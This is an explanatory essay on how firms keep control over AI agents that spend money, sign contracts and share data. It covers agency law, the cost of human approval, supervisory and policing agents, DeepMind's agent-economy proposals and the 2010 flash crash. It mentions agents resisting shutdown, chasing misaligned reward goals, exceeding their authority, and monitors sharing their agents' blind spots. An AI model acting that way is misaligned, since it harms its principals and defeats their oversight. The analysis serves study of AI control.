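# Human control over spending, purchasing and data access when AI agents deal with one another

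## Control over spending, purchasing and data when software acts for people

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers add memory, a method for breaking a large task into steps, and connections to outside software such as a search engine, a company's files or a payment service. The connections matter most for spending, because they let an agent place an order that a chatbot could only draft. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser (Noam Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). Firms have since begun to give agents larger tasks, such as restocking a warehouse or negotiating with suppliers, and the other party may well be an agent too.

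People delegate so that they don't have to attend to every detail, so some loss of detail is intended. The worry is that people lose more than they chose to, and that a firm gradually becomes unable to say what it bought, on what terms, and who now holds its files. AI researchers are already working on one answer, which is to have more agents monitor the first ones. Whether that returns any control to people depends on what "control" means, and a single purchase is enough to show that the word covers several things.

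### One purchase, four abilities

Suppose a manufacturer needs 5,000 bearings. Its buying agent requests a quote from a supplier's sales agent. The sales agent replies with a price and a question about likely demand over the year, so the buying agent opens the manufacturer's production forecast and sends the relevant page. The sales agent then offers 4% off for a twelve-month commitment, and the buying agent accepts and pays the deposit. All this might take less than a minute, and the purchasing manager may not read about it until the next morning, or may never read about it.

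A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The manufacturer is the buying agent's principal, and the supplier is the principal on the other side. The manufacturer delegated to its agent by handing over a task and the authority the task needs, which in this case is access to the forecast and to a bank account. The buying agent may delegate in turn, for instance by starting a second agent to compare freight prices.

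The manufacturer's control over this deal consists of four abilities. It can decide beforehand, either by approving the contract itself or by setting limits, such as no commitment beyond three months. A signed mandate can put those limits into machine-readable form. It can see what happened. It can stop the agent before the acceptance goes out, or at least before the next order. It can correct the result by cancelling, recovering the deposit or holding somebody responsible. Loss of control over money, contracts and data means a decline in these abilities.

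A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. The bank statement will show the deposit but not the forecast. A manager may have a complete log but read it a day late. Money and data also differ on the last ability, because the supplier can refund a deposit but can't forget that the factory runs out of bearings in March.

The European Union's AI Act requires something close to this list for high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its outputs, intervene, and reverse or override what it does. An ordinary purchasing agent probably does not fall under that duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The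 EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

People can lose control of an agent that never rebels. Much writing on AI safety, however, reserves the phrase "loss of control" for a system that gathers power and resists attempts to shut it down. Kolt considers the evidence that current agents pursue their own interests limited but growing. He also gives two reasons why a principal might fail to switch an agent off. The agent may resist, or the shutdown may cost too much. Only the first involves a seizure of power. A firm whose agents place all its orders may have a working off switch but be unable to use it without serious harm to its business.

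### The old problem of acting through others

Firms have always acted through employees, brokers and lawyers, and the law has long dealt with the problems that result. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American common law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". It excludes software, treating a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt, who teaches law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, therefore uses agency law to analyze AI agents without arguing that they already owe anyone legal duties. He sorts the problems into information, authority, loyalty and delegation, all of which arise in the bearings order.

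Economists call the first of these information asymmetry, meaning that the agent has better information than the principal. The manufacturer can't easily tell before the purchase whether a general-purpose agent is good at negotiating for bearings, or afterwards whether 4% was a good discount. A human agent has a legal duty to pass on facts that matter to the principal. But Kolt points out that nobody has a reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports that accurately.

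An agent's authority depends on what its instructions cover. Kolt borrows a well-known test case in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform, which customers and which kinds of transaction. Similarly, "Buy 5,000 bearings at the best price" doesn't cover forecasts or twelve-month commitments. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt cites, observed that the power people hand over can be used for more than the purpose they had in mind. A login provided for buying bearings, for example, can also be used to buy other things. An agent could ask whenever it was unsure, as the law sometimes requires of human agents, but each question takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

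The legal duty of loyalty forbids a human agent to profit personally from the deal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. A software buying agent takes no commission for itself, but companies build these agents for profit, and Kolt raises the case in which one company runs both the agent that buys and the agent that sells. He also notes that an agent might use a user's confidential information for unrelated purposes, such as training new models.

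Agents may also delegate tasks to other agents. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, but software can start one in seconds. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that each subagent adds a point of failure and that stopping the first agent may not stop the others. They also say that methods for detecting when one agent has created another were lacking at the time.

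### Why incentives and monitoring transfer badly

Employers usually use incentives to keep human agents honest. A buyer earns a bonus for savings and loses the job for taking bribes. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots don't necessarily care about money. Developers could try to program an agent to care about its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents, unlike human ones, tend to fail through lack of competence rather than motive. For example, a bonus won't help a system that has mistaken 5,000 bearings for 5,000 boxes of bearings.

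But the people who build, sell and run agents do care about money, so Kolt turns to liability. He would assign it according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. In ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal had, so carelessly applying that rule to software would reward the firm that supervises least.

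Monitoring has its own difficulties. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene in time, and Kolt's argument about cost, speed and scale descends from his. Some of an agent's decisions are also hard to judge even when there is plenty of time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who find that human oversight is hardest to scale up when a task is easy to perform but hard to verify. Purchasing fits that description fairly well, because paying takes an instant but checking that the price was fair means searching the market again.

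Kolt grants that software has an advantage over employees, because an agent can automatically record what it does and researchers can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. A firm may therefore have far better records of its agents than of its staff, but someone still has to read them.

### The arithmetic of approval

The obvious safeguard is human approval, which requires a person to agree to each action before an agent takes it. If a firm ran 200 agents that each made 50 transactions a day, people would have to review 10,000 transactions daily. At two minutes each, that would take about 333 hours, so the firm would need about 42 people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else.

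It could tell them to hurry. At ten seconds per transaction, the load drops to about 28 hours, which four people could manage, but ten seconds is barely enough time to read the supplier's name. Mitchell and colleagues call the usual result approval fatigue, in which users click through one request after another and stop paying attention to what they approve. Much of their evidence comes from people who oversee coding agents and from older research on automation, so applying it to a purchasing desk requires a small inference.

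Most firms would instead approve only the large items, check a sample, or hand the review to another agent.

Requiring approval for large transactions keeps a person in control where a single mistake would do the most harm. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how this could work in procurement. When a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's limit, the system holds the deal and shows the procurement director the terms, the evidence behind them and the rule that triggered the review. Routine reorders go through without review. If one transaction in a hundred crosses the limit, the invented firm's director has 100 cases to read a day, which takes a little over three hours. Nobody reviews the other 9,900, which total $990,000 a day at an average of $100 each. A spending limit also misses acts that involve no payment, such as sending the production forecast.

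Sampling covers small transactions as well as large ones, but nearly all of them go through without a person's approval, and a firm that samples after payment can't stop any. If there are 10,000 transactions in a day, reviewing a random 5% means checking 500, which takes about 17 hours of work. If ten of the 10,000 are bad, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them. If an agent has repeated one error a hundred times, the chance of catching it at least once is above 99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated errors, but it would probably miss a single ruinous contract.

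A supervisory agent, which watches other agents, is the only option that checks everything. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that agents may have to serve as overseers because they can spot problems as fast as problems arise. However, the firm gives up a person's independent judgement. Kolt calls the idea promising but potentially perilous, since supervisory agents are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and a failure does more damage once people rely on them. Chan and colleagues note that agents built on the same components may fail in the same ways. A supervisor that runs on the buying agent's own model might therefore approve the request for the forecast for the same reason the buying agent did.

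People still have to review what the supervising system flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate transactions, they receive about 100 false alarms a day. At 10% they receive 1,000, which again means 33 hours of reading. The firm has also given a second system access to its payments and files.

How much control a supervising agent provides depends largely on what it may do when it finds a problem. An audit agent examines records or proposed actions and reports what it finds. A policing agent can also intervene, by blocking an action, withdrawing a permission or suspending an agent. The distinction matters because, as Kolt writes, monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. If an audit agent flags the bearings contract at three in the morning, the manufacturer can see the problem and may be able to correct it, but the contract stands until someone is awake to act,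 whereas a policing agent could have put it on hold.

Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between activity logs, which help investigators trace a harm afterwards, and real-time monitoring, which can pause a large transaction until someone confirms that the user approved it. They note that a real-time monitor can catch only what it can recognise immediately, so a policing agent of this kind suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. It is less suited to judging whether a price is fair. A policing agent may also block a payment by mistake, which may halt a production line. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could ask for human review when a monitor impedes their agent, though the agent would then have to wait for a person again.

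### Directors never approved every purchase either

A company director might find these concerns exaggerated. Boards of large firms never read 10,000 purchase orders a day. They set budgets, gave managers signing limits and paid auditors to sample the books. Theory supports this view too. Kolt notes that complete monitoring of human agents is rarely possible, because it costs too much or requires the expertise that the principal hired the agent to provide. If the same is true of AI agents, they are simply more staff, and the firm has as much control as it had before.

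The objection is right about deciding beforehand, but the old arrangement also depended on having people do the buying and selling. Human buyers worked slowly enough for a monthly check to catch a bad habit before it became ruinous, whereas agents, according to Chan and colleagues, may take several consequential actions before a human notices. Two hundred buyers also made different mistakes, while agents that share a model may all make the same one at the same time. Buyers could lose their jobs or be sued. A salesperson might well have called to ask whether the customer really meant to order 5,000 boxes, a check that is lost when agents act for both sides.

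The managers who remain may also get worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues return to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to step in when it fails. For example, a purchasing manager who has not negotiated for two years is poorly placed to judge whether a 4% discount is a good one.

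These differences are matters of degree, and a firm can check them. If it runs six agents on different models at roughly human pace, and a named manager answers for what each one buys, it has a familiar management problem and the director's objection holds. Budgets and signing limits still exist when a firm runs 200 copies of one agent that trade overnight with suppliers' agents, but the firm no longer has the slowness, the variety or the salesperson's phone call.

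## Google DeepMind's argument about an economy of agents

A firm whose agents trade overnight needs other agents to trade with. Once its suppliers, customers and rivals run agents too, the agents together make up a market, and one firm's decision to supervise its own agents carefully may not count for much. *Virtual Agent Economies*, which Nenad Tomašev and six colleagues published in September 2025, makes the case for worrying about the market as a whole. The argument has four premises:

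1. Agents transact faster, and in greater numbers, than people can directly oversee.
2. Unless somebody changes course, these transactions will grow into an economy that nobody planned.
3. That economy will be permeable, meaning that failures among the agents will spread to human markets.
4. No single company or government can change this, because permeability depends on what everyone does.

Tomašev and colleagues treat the arrival of an economy of agents as inevitable and ask how to steer it. They conclude that people should design its rules, incentives and infrastructure now, and that some of the supervision will have to be automatic.

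### Unplanned and permeable

Programmers call a closed environment where software can run without damaging anything outside a "sandbox". Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another. They hope these markets can be contained, but expect that by default little will separate them from the rest of the economy.

Google DeepMind's paper describes agent economies along two dimensions. The first is how the economy arises. It is emergent if it results from many separate decisions to adopt agents, and intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose. The second is permeability, which is how much events inside the economy affect the outside world and vice versa.

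The bearings order belongs to an economy that is emergent, because each firm adopted an agent for its own reasons, and permeable, because the deposit was real money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that in this case "sandbox" just means agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

A pilot scheme could be intentional and still permeable. For example, Google DeepMind suggests testing an agent economy on a university campus's energy grid. That market would be deliberately designed, but a bad trade could still raise the electricity bill.

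A simulation is the clearest example of an economy that is both intentional and close to impermeable. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes artificial economies in which policymakers could introduce a tax reform and watch how simulated households, firms and banks respond. The failure of a simulated bank would not affect anyone's real savings.

The remaining combination is an economy that is both emergent and impermeable. For example, the agents inside a software company might begin swapping computing time for credits that nobody outside the company accepts. Nobody would have planned this market, and outsiders would lose nothing if the credits became worthless. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some separation might arise on its own if people and agents find it awkward to do business with each other.

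Permeability comes in degrees. An economy with no connection to the outside would be useless, and even a simulated economy may affect the real one if its findings lead to a change in a tax. Permeability can also differ between money and data. If the manufacturer gives its buying agent a prepaid account holding $5,000, the agent can lose no more than $5,000 of the manufacturer's cash, but the account doesn't keep the production forecast private.

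### Why a firm might drop human approval

The manufacturer could require a person to approve every deal, but approval takes staff and time, so a rival without it can quote sooner and charge less. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to lose ground to companies willing to hand control to AI systems, and possibly to become unable to compete at all.

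An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if every firm would prefer to keep approval. Two wholesalers, Ash and Birch, share a market worth $24 million a year in gross profit. Human approval costs each firm $2 million a year and prevents $5 million in losses from bad deals. If only one firm drops approval, its faster quotes win $6 million of gross profit from the other. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

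| | Birch keeps approval | Birch drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps approval | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 4, Birch 13 |
| Ash drops approval | Ash 13, Birch 4 | Ash 7, Birch 7 |

If both firms keep approval, each earns half the market minus the cost of approval, or 12 − 2 = 10. If only Ash drops it, Ash wins customers worth 6 from Birch and earns 12 + 6 − 5 = 13, while Birch earns 12 − 6 − 2 = 4. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, and each earns 12 − 5 = 7.

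Ash does better by dropping approval whatever Birch does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if Birch keeps approval, and 7 instead of 4 if Birch drops it. Birch faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop approval and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept it.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026) tell a parable with the same structure. A hundred fishing boats hear a warning that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. How many will turn back next time? Norms, reputation and law give people some reason for restraint, but Bariach and Law write that agents do not have these yet. They worry that well-behaved agents will lose out to less scrupulous ones. The wholesalers' table suggests that well-meaning firms could have the same problem.

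The dilemma depends on these numbers. A firm gains by dropping approval only if the cost of approval plus the business it would lose by keeping it exceeds the losses that approval prevents. In this example, the cost and lost business total 8 (2 + 6), and the prevented losses are 5.

Liability could reverse the inequality, because Ash counts only the losses it has to pay for. If a court made Ash compensate the suppliers and customers whom its agents harm, and this added more than $3 million a year to the expected losses of a firm without approval, both firms would keep approval. An insurer could have the same effect by charging $4 million more to cover a firm without approval, though it would need records of past losses to set that price. Customers could also have this effect if most of them valued a human check. If dropping approval therefore won only $2 million of business, the comparison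 would be $4 million against $5 million, and both firms would keep approval. Such a preference seems plausible among customers buying hospital equipment, but less so among those buying printer paper.

The wholesalers would have a third choice if they could use agents to police other agents. Suppose a policing agent costs $0.5 million a year, causes no delay and prevents $3 million of the $5 million in losses. If both firms used one, each would earn $9.5 million, nearly as much as with human approval. A firm that went back to human approval would earn only $4 million, and one that dropped supervision would earn $7 million, so neither would gain by switching. Competition would then favour supervised agents over unsupervised ones, but people would still no longer decide on individual deals. This also assumes that the policing agent prevents most of the losses.

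Governments could make human approval mandatory for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues propose such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't.

### When the economy needs people less

Kulveit and colleagues address much more than purchasing. They argue that people influence the economy visibly and deliberately when they strike, boycott companies or buy products that match their values, but that they have more influence because the economy needs their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

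Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. A shop sells coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI systems replace that work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. No company has to intend this result, and Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen even if each AI system followed its instructions.

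A purchasing department is a small-scale example of this. Human buyers can object to a dubious order, and the firm has to take some notice because it needs buyers. Once agents place the orders, the firm no longer has that reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms to stop investing in human skills in anticipation of automation, before it arrives, which would add to the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

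Google DeepMind's argument distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through share ownership or public payments, but make a shrinking proportion of the economy's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

The milder outcome is easier to connect with delegated purchasing. A shareholder can collect dividends from a firm whose agents make every purchase without knowing what they buy. But shareholders can also replace the management, and they would not obviously lose that power just because agents handle the orders. The argument for absolute disempowerment has to assume much more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.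 The disappearance of most human work does seem to require that assumption, but Ash and Birch's dilemma does not, since agents that only quote faster would create it.

### What economists expect

Firms face this pressure because agents have something to offer. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, explains the benefits in terms of transaction costs. These are the costs of using a market, including learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine what a firm does for itself and what it buys from others. Agents could do much of this work very cheaply, so a manufacturer that used to ask three suppliers for a quote could ask three hundred.

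Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first where there are many options and they are hard to evaluate, as in hiring, renting and business procurement. They also expect agents to help people who rarely make a certain kind of deal. A family may buy a home once a decade from someone who sells them every week, and an agent that draws on millions of past sales could reduce the family's disadvantage.

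Some of these savings would increase control. An agent that checks every delivery against the contract could alert the manufacturer to a short shipment that nobody had time to notice before. Still, Shahidi and colleagues consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question, and they warn that adoption may make sense for each user but lead to a poor result overall. They disclose that one of the five, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon when they wrote the chapter.

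Google DeepMind's researchers expect agents to do best when the person or company they act for has simple wishes. Someone selling a house wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, layout, noise and dozens of other things, and small errors about each can add up to a bad choice. Even buying bearings can become complicated if the supplier's agent offers a discount for a twelve-month commitment and asks about next year's demand.

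Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain why even a skilled agent may pursue the wrong goal. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results, but they can't write a reward that covers every situation, just as two firms can't write a contract that covers every contingency. Suppose developers rewarded a buying agent for large discounts. The agent might have learned to seek good value, or only the biggest percentage off. Nobody could tell which from routine orders, but the difference would show up when the only way to get 4% off was to accept a bad contract. Hadfield and Koh conclude that people cannot be sure what agents are optimising.

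Hadfield and Koh note that prices will still reflect what people want if the market is large and these mistakes are independent and average out to zero. This no longer holds if many agents lean towards the same marketplace, someone manipulates them all in the same way, or many firms run copies of one agent. But they also cite work by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices push prices down enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

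The argument that AI agents will improve matching has a similar weakness. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for partners on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, even a small error in how a clone represents its owner leads to a worse match than the owner would get by meeting just two people in person.

Hadfield and Koh also discuss who should make the final decision when people and agents work in sequence. In a model by Zhong, it should be whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced. Say a purchasing manager corrects 60% of bad orders and spoils 2% of good ones, a ratio of 30, while an agent corrects 80% and spoils 4%, a ratio of 20. The manager should then go last. If fatigue cuts the manager's corrections to 20%, the ratio drops to 10 and the agent should go last. The model therefore gives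 no permanent reason for human approval, but a firm can use it to decide what to measure before giving up that approval. The model counts only errors, so it leaves out any value a firm places on having a person answer for the decision.

### What Tomašev and colleagues propose

The proposals in *Virtual Agent Economies* vary widely in detail, and those on identity are the most developed. Each agent would have a decentralised identifier, a unique name under its owner's control that links to the cryptographic keys other parties need to verify it. Agents would also carry verifiable credentials, such as a marketplace's signed statement that a sales agent had completed 400 orders. The manufacturer's buying agent would check the signature, but would accept the statement only if it trusted the marketplace. Regulators could withdraw credentials from agents that broke the rules, and the law might ban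 dealings with unregistered agents.

Two further tools deal with fraud and privacy. Proof of personhood would stop one person from creating thousands of false identities to claim a larger share of a shared resource. People could provide this proof through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Zero-knowledge proofs let an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, so the buying agent could show that it had enough money without disclosing its budget.

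All of this would help the manufacturer know whom its agent was dealing with, but it would not help much with the agent's own judgement. A credential records past performance, and an agent with an excellent record could still send the production forecast to a supplier whose identity it had verified correctly.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. Automated overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider instability. Automated adjudicators would then put temporary holds on accounts or transactions and gather the relevant records. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The paper's closing recommendations describe two tiers instead, with a single automated tier handling both monitoring and freezes. Both versions use policing agents for the automated work and rely on tamper-proof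 ledgers and standard audit trails.

The proposal divides the labour clearly, but it does not specify who would run and pay for the overseers, how long a hold could last, or how many false alarms would be acceptable. The human experts would also depend on the automated tiers to send them cases, so if an overseer makes the same mistake as the agent it watches, the case never reaches a person. Tomašev and colleagues accept that oversight agents need a broader system of governance around them to be effective.

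Tomašev and colleagues' ideas about accountability are less developed. They list seven possible causes of a harmful action, including a flawed model, a malicious user and an unforeseen interaction between agents. Because it may be impossible to single out one cause, they recommend that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a company. They don't explain whose money would pay the damages.

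Hadfield and Koh look more closely at that problem and describe two possible solutions. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for all its actions. They see a difficulty with this, because the law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor avoid. The other solution is legal personhood, under which agents could sue and be sued and would need assets of their own that a court could seize. Personhood might leave an injured supplier with a claim against an agent that has almost no money.

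Tomašev and colleagues also want to use markets to steer agents. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they propose auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of a special agent currency. Agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power and datasets, and the result would count as fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Unusually high bids might need further approval. They admit that equal budgets would not make the auctions equal, because better agents may bid more cleverly.

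A separate agent currency would also reduce permeability, since a crash in its value need not directly affect dollars or euros. Tomašev and colleagues suggest human oversight where people exchange it for ordinary money, and smaller community currencies that could confine a failure to one network. They do not settle who would issue the main currency or how much of it people could exchange. Their idea of "mission economies", in which markets direct agents towards public goals such as tackling climate change, is even vaguer. They acknowledge that mission-based policies have not yet achieved the intended results in many areas.

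The remaining recommendations, all brief, are open technical standards, supervised pilot schemes, worker training and a stronger safety net, possibly including a negative income tax. Of these, the pilots deserve the most attention because they could produce evidence on whether the rest of the programme works.

### How the premises look in 2026

People cannot follow large groups of agents in detail. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten agents and would outlaw large swarms. That figure is his judgement, not a measurement. He mentions that OpenAI recently used about 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem. Agents therefore already operate on a scale that people cannot supervise, but those agents were doing mathematics, which is quite different from spending a company's money.

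Evidence about unattended buying and selling is much weaker. Tomašev and colleagues base their forecast on the growing use of agents and on new technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, not on a count of purchases. Kulveit and colleagues list "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" among the things researchers should track. A useful figure would have to separate orders that an agent completed alone from orders that it prepared and a person placed. It would also have to include the orders' value, since a million purchases of computing time at a cent each come to only $10,000.

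Shahidi and colleagues report that agents already shop, negotiate and search product listings, though imperfectly. They also write that the full product they envision does not yet exist. In November 2026, Bariach and Law still described agents trading and competing with one another as something that would happen soon. A large economy of unattended agents is therefore best treated as a forecast, as is the claim that it will outpace human oversight.

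The claim that nobody is planning this economy is better supported. Companies designed the protocols and the agents, but nobody designed the market that may result. Hadfield and Koh found in 2025 that agents lacked the identity and registration systems that markets rely on for people and firms.

The claim that no single actor can change permeability seems too strong. It is true of the bearings manufacturer and most other firms, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that platforms can decide whether to admit or exclude rival agents. If a marketplace with a large share of online sales required a person to confirm every order above $500, permeability would change for millions of buyers at once. But a platform with that much power might use it to protect its own agent from competition.

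An agent that pays a supplier in dollars is already part of the human economy, so an agent economy that uses ordinary money is almost certainly permeable. It is less clear how much damage a failure could do. Tomašev and colleagues say this depends partly on how much economic activity passes through agents, the figure that is missing, and on how quickly one agent's mistake sets off others. Their main example of mistakes spreading this way is the flash crash of 2010, which they attribute to trading programs far simpler than today's agents.

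## The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. During the crash, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The crash is the best documented case of trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could follow, so it is a fair test of Google DeepMind's concern about speed and scale. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, published the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September. The two commissions took no position on its conclusions.

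### A large order with no price limit

The Greek debt crisis had unsettled investors all day, and by 2:30 p.m., before the crash, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed in a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary. Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

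Those settings made the program sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a combination of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, while this time the whole order took 20 minutes. The program did what people at the company had set it to do, but they had given it no instruction for a collapsing price.

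### How reselling sped up the selling

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders and other middlemen. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell huge numbers of contracts but rarely hold more than three or four thousand at a time. These firms built up a net holding of about 3,300 E-Minis, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. During those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume, so almost all of their trading was buying and reselling.

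The selling program measured only volume, so it responded to this activity by selling faster. Suppose, for example, that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute and the program begins by selling 9% of that, or 900. If investors buy the 900 and keep them, total volume is 10,900, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that, or 981.

Now suppose fast traders buy each contract first, and it changes hands ten more times within the minute before an investor keeps it. The same 900 contracts produce 900 + 9,000 = 9,900 trades. Total volume is 19,900, and the program sells 1,791 contracts in the next minute.

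| Minute | Program sells if investors buy directly | Program sells if each contract changes hands ten more times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,791 |
| 3 | 988 | 2,673 |
| 4 | 989 | 3,546 |

Sales level off at 989 contracts a minute with direct buying but nearly quadruple in three minutes with reselling, although investors want no more contracts than before. If each contract is resold *r* times, every contract the program sells adds 0.09 × (1 + *r*) contracts to its sales in the next minute. This is 0.99 at ten resales and 1.08 at eleven. Above 1, sales accelerate until the order is complete. A minimum price or a cap on contracts per minute would stop this acceleration.

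CFTC and SEC staff found that the real program also sped up as volume rose, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The most extreme burst of reselling came at 2:45. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone required the program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts. By then, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050. The E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds.

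### The spread to individual shares

Firms that profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap E-Minis while selling either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the fall to the stock market, where SPY dropped by over 6%.

Many share-trading firms had set their programs to pause after a sharp price move so that people could assess the situation. When the programs paused at about 2:45 p.m., the people who took over did not know whether the prices were data errors or a sign of a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A few firms went on trading by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others offered to buy less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Each firm's caution was sensible, but the combined effect was to leave the market with very few buyers.

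Sell orders kept arriving anyway. Many came from ordinary investors who had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. Such an order can trigger a sale without setting a minimum price the owner will accept, and the mutual fund's program had also lacked a minimum. With real buyers gone, some orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that dealers post to meet their duty to quote at all times.

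Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Over 98% of the shares traded in that period stayed within 10% of their 2:40 prices, but many of the extreme trades came from retail customers who had nothing to do with index futures.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), known as Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

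The five-second pause probably worked by interrupting the exchange of orders between programs while new buy orders built up. It was too short for people to deliberate. The mutual fund's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising.

Stop Logic is a circuit breaker, a fixed rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. A circuit breaker needs a quantity that a computer can measure without judgement, such as a price. It also needs a single venue that all the activity passes through, and an operator with the authority to halt everyone there. CME had all of this for the E-Mini. Shares traded on several exchanges, where many firms paused separately while orders from everyone else continued. Most of the damage to individual shares came after the E-Mini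 had started to recover.

The SEC announced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500 after a preliminary report that May. Current rules also link the share and futures markets more closely. Newsquawk's *US equity market circuit breakers* (2025) lists 15-minute halts in index futures after falls of 7% and 13%, and a halt for the rest of the day after 20%. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the 20% rule stops shares and index futures together. The May 6 fall would probably have triggered the 7% halt, because the main indices were already down over 4% before dropping another 5–6%. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes Velocity Logic, a CME rule against prices moving too far too fast.

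The reforms that followed the 2010 crash have limits. On August 24, 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the funds' holdings, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

### Cancelling the trades

After the market closed on May 6, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made at 60% or more above or below the share's 2:40 p.m. price. If that price was $40, a sale at $16 was canceled, but a sale at $17 stood.

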